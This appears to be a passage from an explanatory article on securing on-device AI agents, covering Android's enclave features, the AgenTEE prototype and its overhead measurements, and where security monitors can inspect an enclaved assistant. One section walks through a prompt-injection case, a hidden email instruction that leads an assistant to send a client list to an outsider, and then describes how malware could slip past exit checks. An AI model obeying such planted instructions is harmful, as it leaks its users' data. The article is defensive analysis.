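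Google doesn't seem to have published a list of phones with AI seal. The closest guide is its requirements for Gemini Intelligence, a set of assistant features. Google requires pKVM, at least 12 GB of memory, a flagship processor and a recent version of Gemini Nano. heise's *Gemini Intelligence with high hardware requirements for smartphones* reports that these requirements exclude the Pixel 9 series, Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 7 and the Xiaomi 17, among others. A phone that qualifies has pKVM, the hypervisor that AI seal needs, but may not have AI seal itself. A phone could also fail for an unrelated reason, such as having too little memory.

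### AgenTEE: a separate enclave for each part of an agent

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) places the agent program, the runtime and any outside applications in separate virtual machines. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a processor extension that protects a virtual machine's memory from both the hypervisor and the operating system. Arm calls these protected machines realms.

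Realms are meant to reduce the amount of software that has to be free of serious flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues estimate that a hypervisor has about 300,000 lines of code, while the CCA firmware that manages realms has about 27,000. They also argue that Android's protected virtual machines lack hardware-enforced protection, although Google calls AI seal "hardware-isolated". The processor does enforce Android's memory tables, but the hypervisor controls their contents, so a flaw in the hypervisor could expose the enclave. The two approaches may eventually merge, since Google's documentation allows protected virtual machines to run as realms. Islet, another research project, already has a design for running Android services, including AI inference, in a realm, where apps can call them like ordinary Android services.

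In AgenTEE, each realm starts with publicly available software and uses attestation to prove this to its owner. The owner then sends the private part over an encrypted connection. For example, the model's developer sends the weights, and the agent's developer sends the agent's code and standing instructions. The first attestation identifies the runtime but not the model, because the weights arrive later. The realms also verify each other before they exchange messages through shared memory that Android can't read.

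#### Whom does it protect?

AgenTEE is designed to keep each developer's secrets from the device's operating system and from other developers. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices. An ordinary app outside the realms accepts the user's request and returns the answer, so malware that controlled Android could read or change both. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes.

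#### Measured overhead

Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed but reported no attempted attacks, so the case for AgenTEE's security rests on its design. No commercial hardware with CCA was available, so they used OpenCCA, a prototype of the architecture, on a small, inexpensive computer, the Radxa Rock 5B. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models, and compared AgenTEE with the same software running as ordinary processes. The table shows the median time for nine requests, from the agent's request to the model's complete answer.

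| Agent | Model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot | Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner | GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner | Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues list 4.08% for the last case, but their times give 4.9%. Both figures fit their main result, an overhead below 5.15%. For inference alone, the highest overhead was 6.57%, with the chatbot and GPT-2 Medium. In most cases, at least half of the extra time came from virtualization itself, since AgenTEE was at most 2.52% slower than ordinary virtual machines.

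An extra 5% would hardly matter to most users, but the prototype took more than four and a half minutes to answer a chatbot request with Llama. Modern phones should be much faster. They also often run models on a graphics processor or neural processing unit (NPU), neither of which the test included. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a later version of CCA to let realms use these chips securely, which could change the overhead.

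### Signals from firmware and AI processors

Security companies also want evidence from below the operating system without putting the agent in an enclave. A PC's main firmware, often called the BIOS, is the built-in software that starts the computer before Windows loads. An attacker who changes it may gain control before any ordinary security software starts.

*On-device AI security moves below the OS in AI PCs* (Villamil, 2026) reports on an August interview with managers from Intel and Dell at a conference held by CrowdStrike, which sponsored the coverage. Dell's Lori Zwilling said security analysts would receive the integrity status of the BIOS and alerts about firmware tampering. Intel's Todd Cramer said CrowdStrike was announcing its first AI model to run on an Intel NPU in a Dell computer, as part of a product that protects sensitive data.

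Dell's signals come from the hardware and firmware, while CrowdStrike's model uses the NPU to classify data locally. This doesn't mean it monitors other models on the same chip. The article also describes security information from the NPU but doesn't explain what the chip would report. Neither manager gave accuracy figures.

| Technology | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| pKVM | In use on Android phones, and certified in 2025 |
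| AI seal | Announced in October 2026, with inference through AICore still to come |
| AgenTEE | Research prototype from April 2026 |
| Dell's firmware signals | Presented as part of Dell's hardware-assisted detection, but Zwilling described what analysts were "going to see" |
| CrowdStrike's model on an Intel NPU | Announced at the August 2026 event |

An NPU activity log could reveal models that leave the main processor idle. But it would probably show only that the chip was busy, and video calls can also use the chip, for example to blur the background. A firmware signal that the BIOS is unaltered is a reason to trust how the computer started, but an agent on that computer can still email a document to a stranger.

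### What can security software see when the data is in an enclave?

Suppose an employee's AI assistant runs entirely inside an enclave and reads an email with a hidden instruction to send a list of clients to an outsider. The enclave prevents malware in Android from reading the client list in its memory, but it also prevents the company's security software in Android from reading the prompt, the hidden instruction or the model's output.

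If the assistant sends messages through an ordinary mail app, the software may see the outsider's address when the request leaves the enclave, but it may see only an encrypted connection if the assistant connects to the mail server itself. The company could move the check elsewhere, but each location has a weakness.

| Location of the check | What it could inspect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
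| In Android | Network connections and actions in other apps | Everything that stays in the enclave, and any activity a compromised system hides |
| Inside the enclave | Prompts, retrieved data and tool calls | False requests from a compromised system |
| At the enclave's exit | Each answer or action before it leaves | Harmful text in a message to a permitted recipient |
| On the remote service | The requests it receives, and the attestation | Actions that don't use that service |

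#### A monitor inside the enclave

A monitor inside the enclave could read the same text as the model and stop a tool call. Before sending the assistant any account keys, the company could use attestation to confirm that the monitor had started. A compromised system could still shut down the whole enclave, so the company should treat a missing report as a warning.

The company might not be able to install its own monitor, because Google allows only signed virtual machine images to start and restricts which apps can create or inspect these machines. The company would probably need the phone maker's cooperation. The monitor would also need some of the enclave's memory.

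A monitor that copies prompts to a central log would remove much of the privacy that the enclave provides. The problem is especially clear for encrypted messaging, whose users assume that only the participants can read a conversation. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), don't resolve this conflict. A monitor could send only a verdict, such as "blocked an unknown recipient", but users would need a way to check that it sent nothing else. Publishing the monitor's source code and attesting to the version on the phone would help.

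#### Checks on what leaves

A check at the exit needs less access to private data. It could apply CapLite's rule, which would block the email in the example because the employee never mentioned the outsider's address.

This works only if the request is genuine. Malware that controls Android could pretend to be the employee and ask the assistant to send the client list to the outsider. The check would allow the email because the address would be in the request. The malware could also ask for one summary after another and collect the answers as they left the enclave. Limiting the number of requests would slow this down. For an important action, the company could require confirmation on a second device, which malware on the phone doesn't control.

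#### Records outside the enclave

Android is also due to show users which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. A user could see that an assistant had opened their mail app overnight, but not what it had read. Because Android itself would display this history, malware with full control of the system might be able to change it.

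Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* that Google has added intrusion logging to Android's Advanced Protection Mode. Investigators can trust such logs more if the phone has already sent a copy elsewhere, because malware that later takes over the phone can't change that copy. The malware can still falsify anything the phone logs after the takeover.
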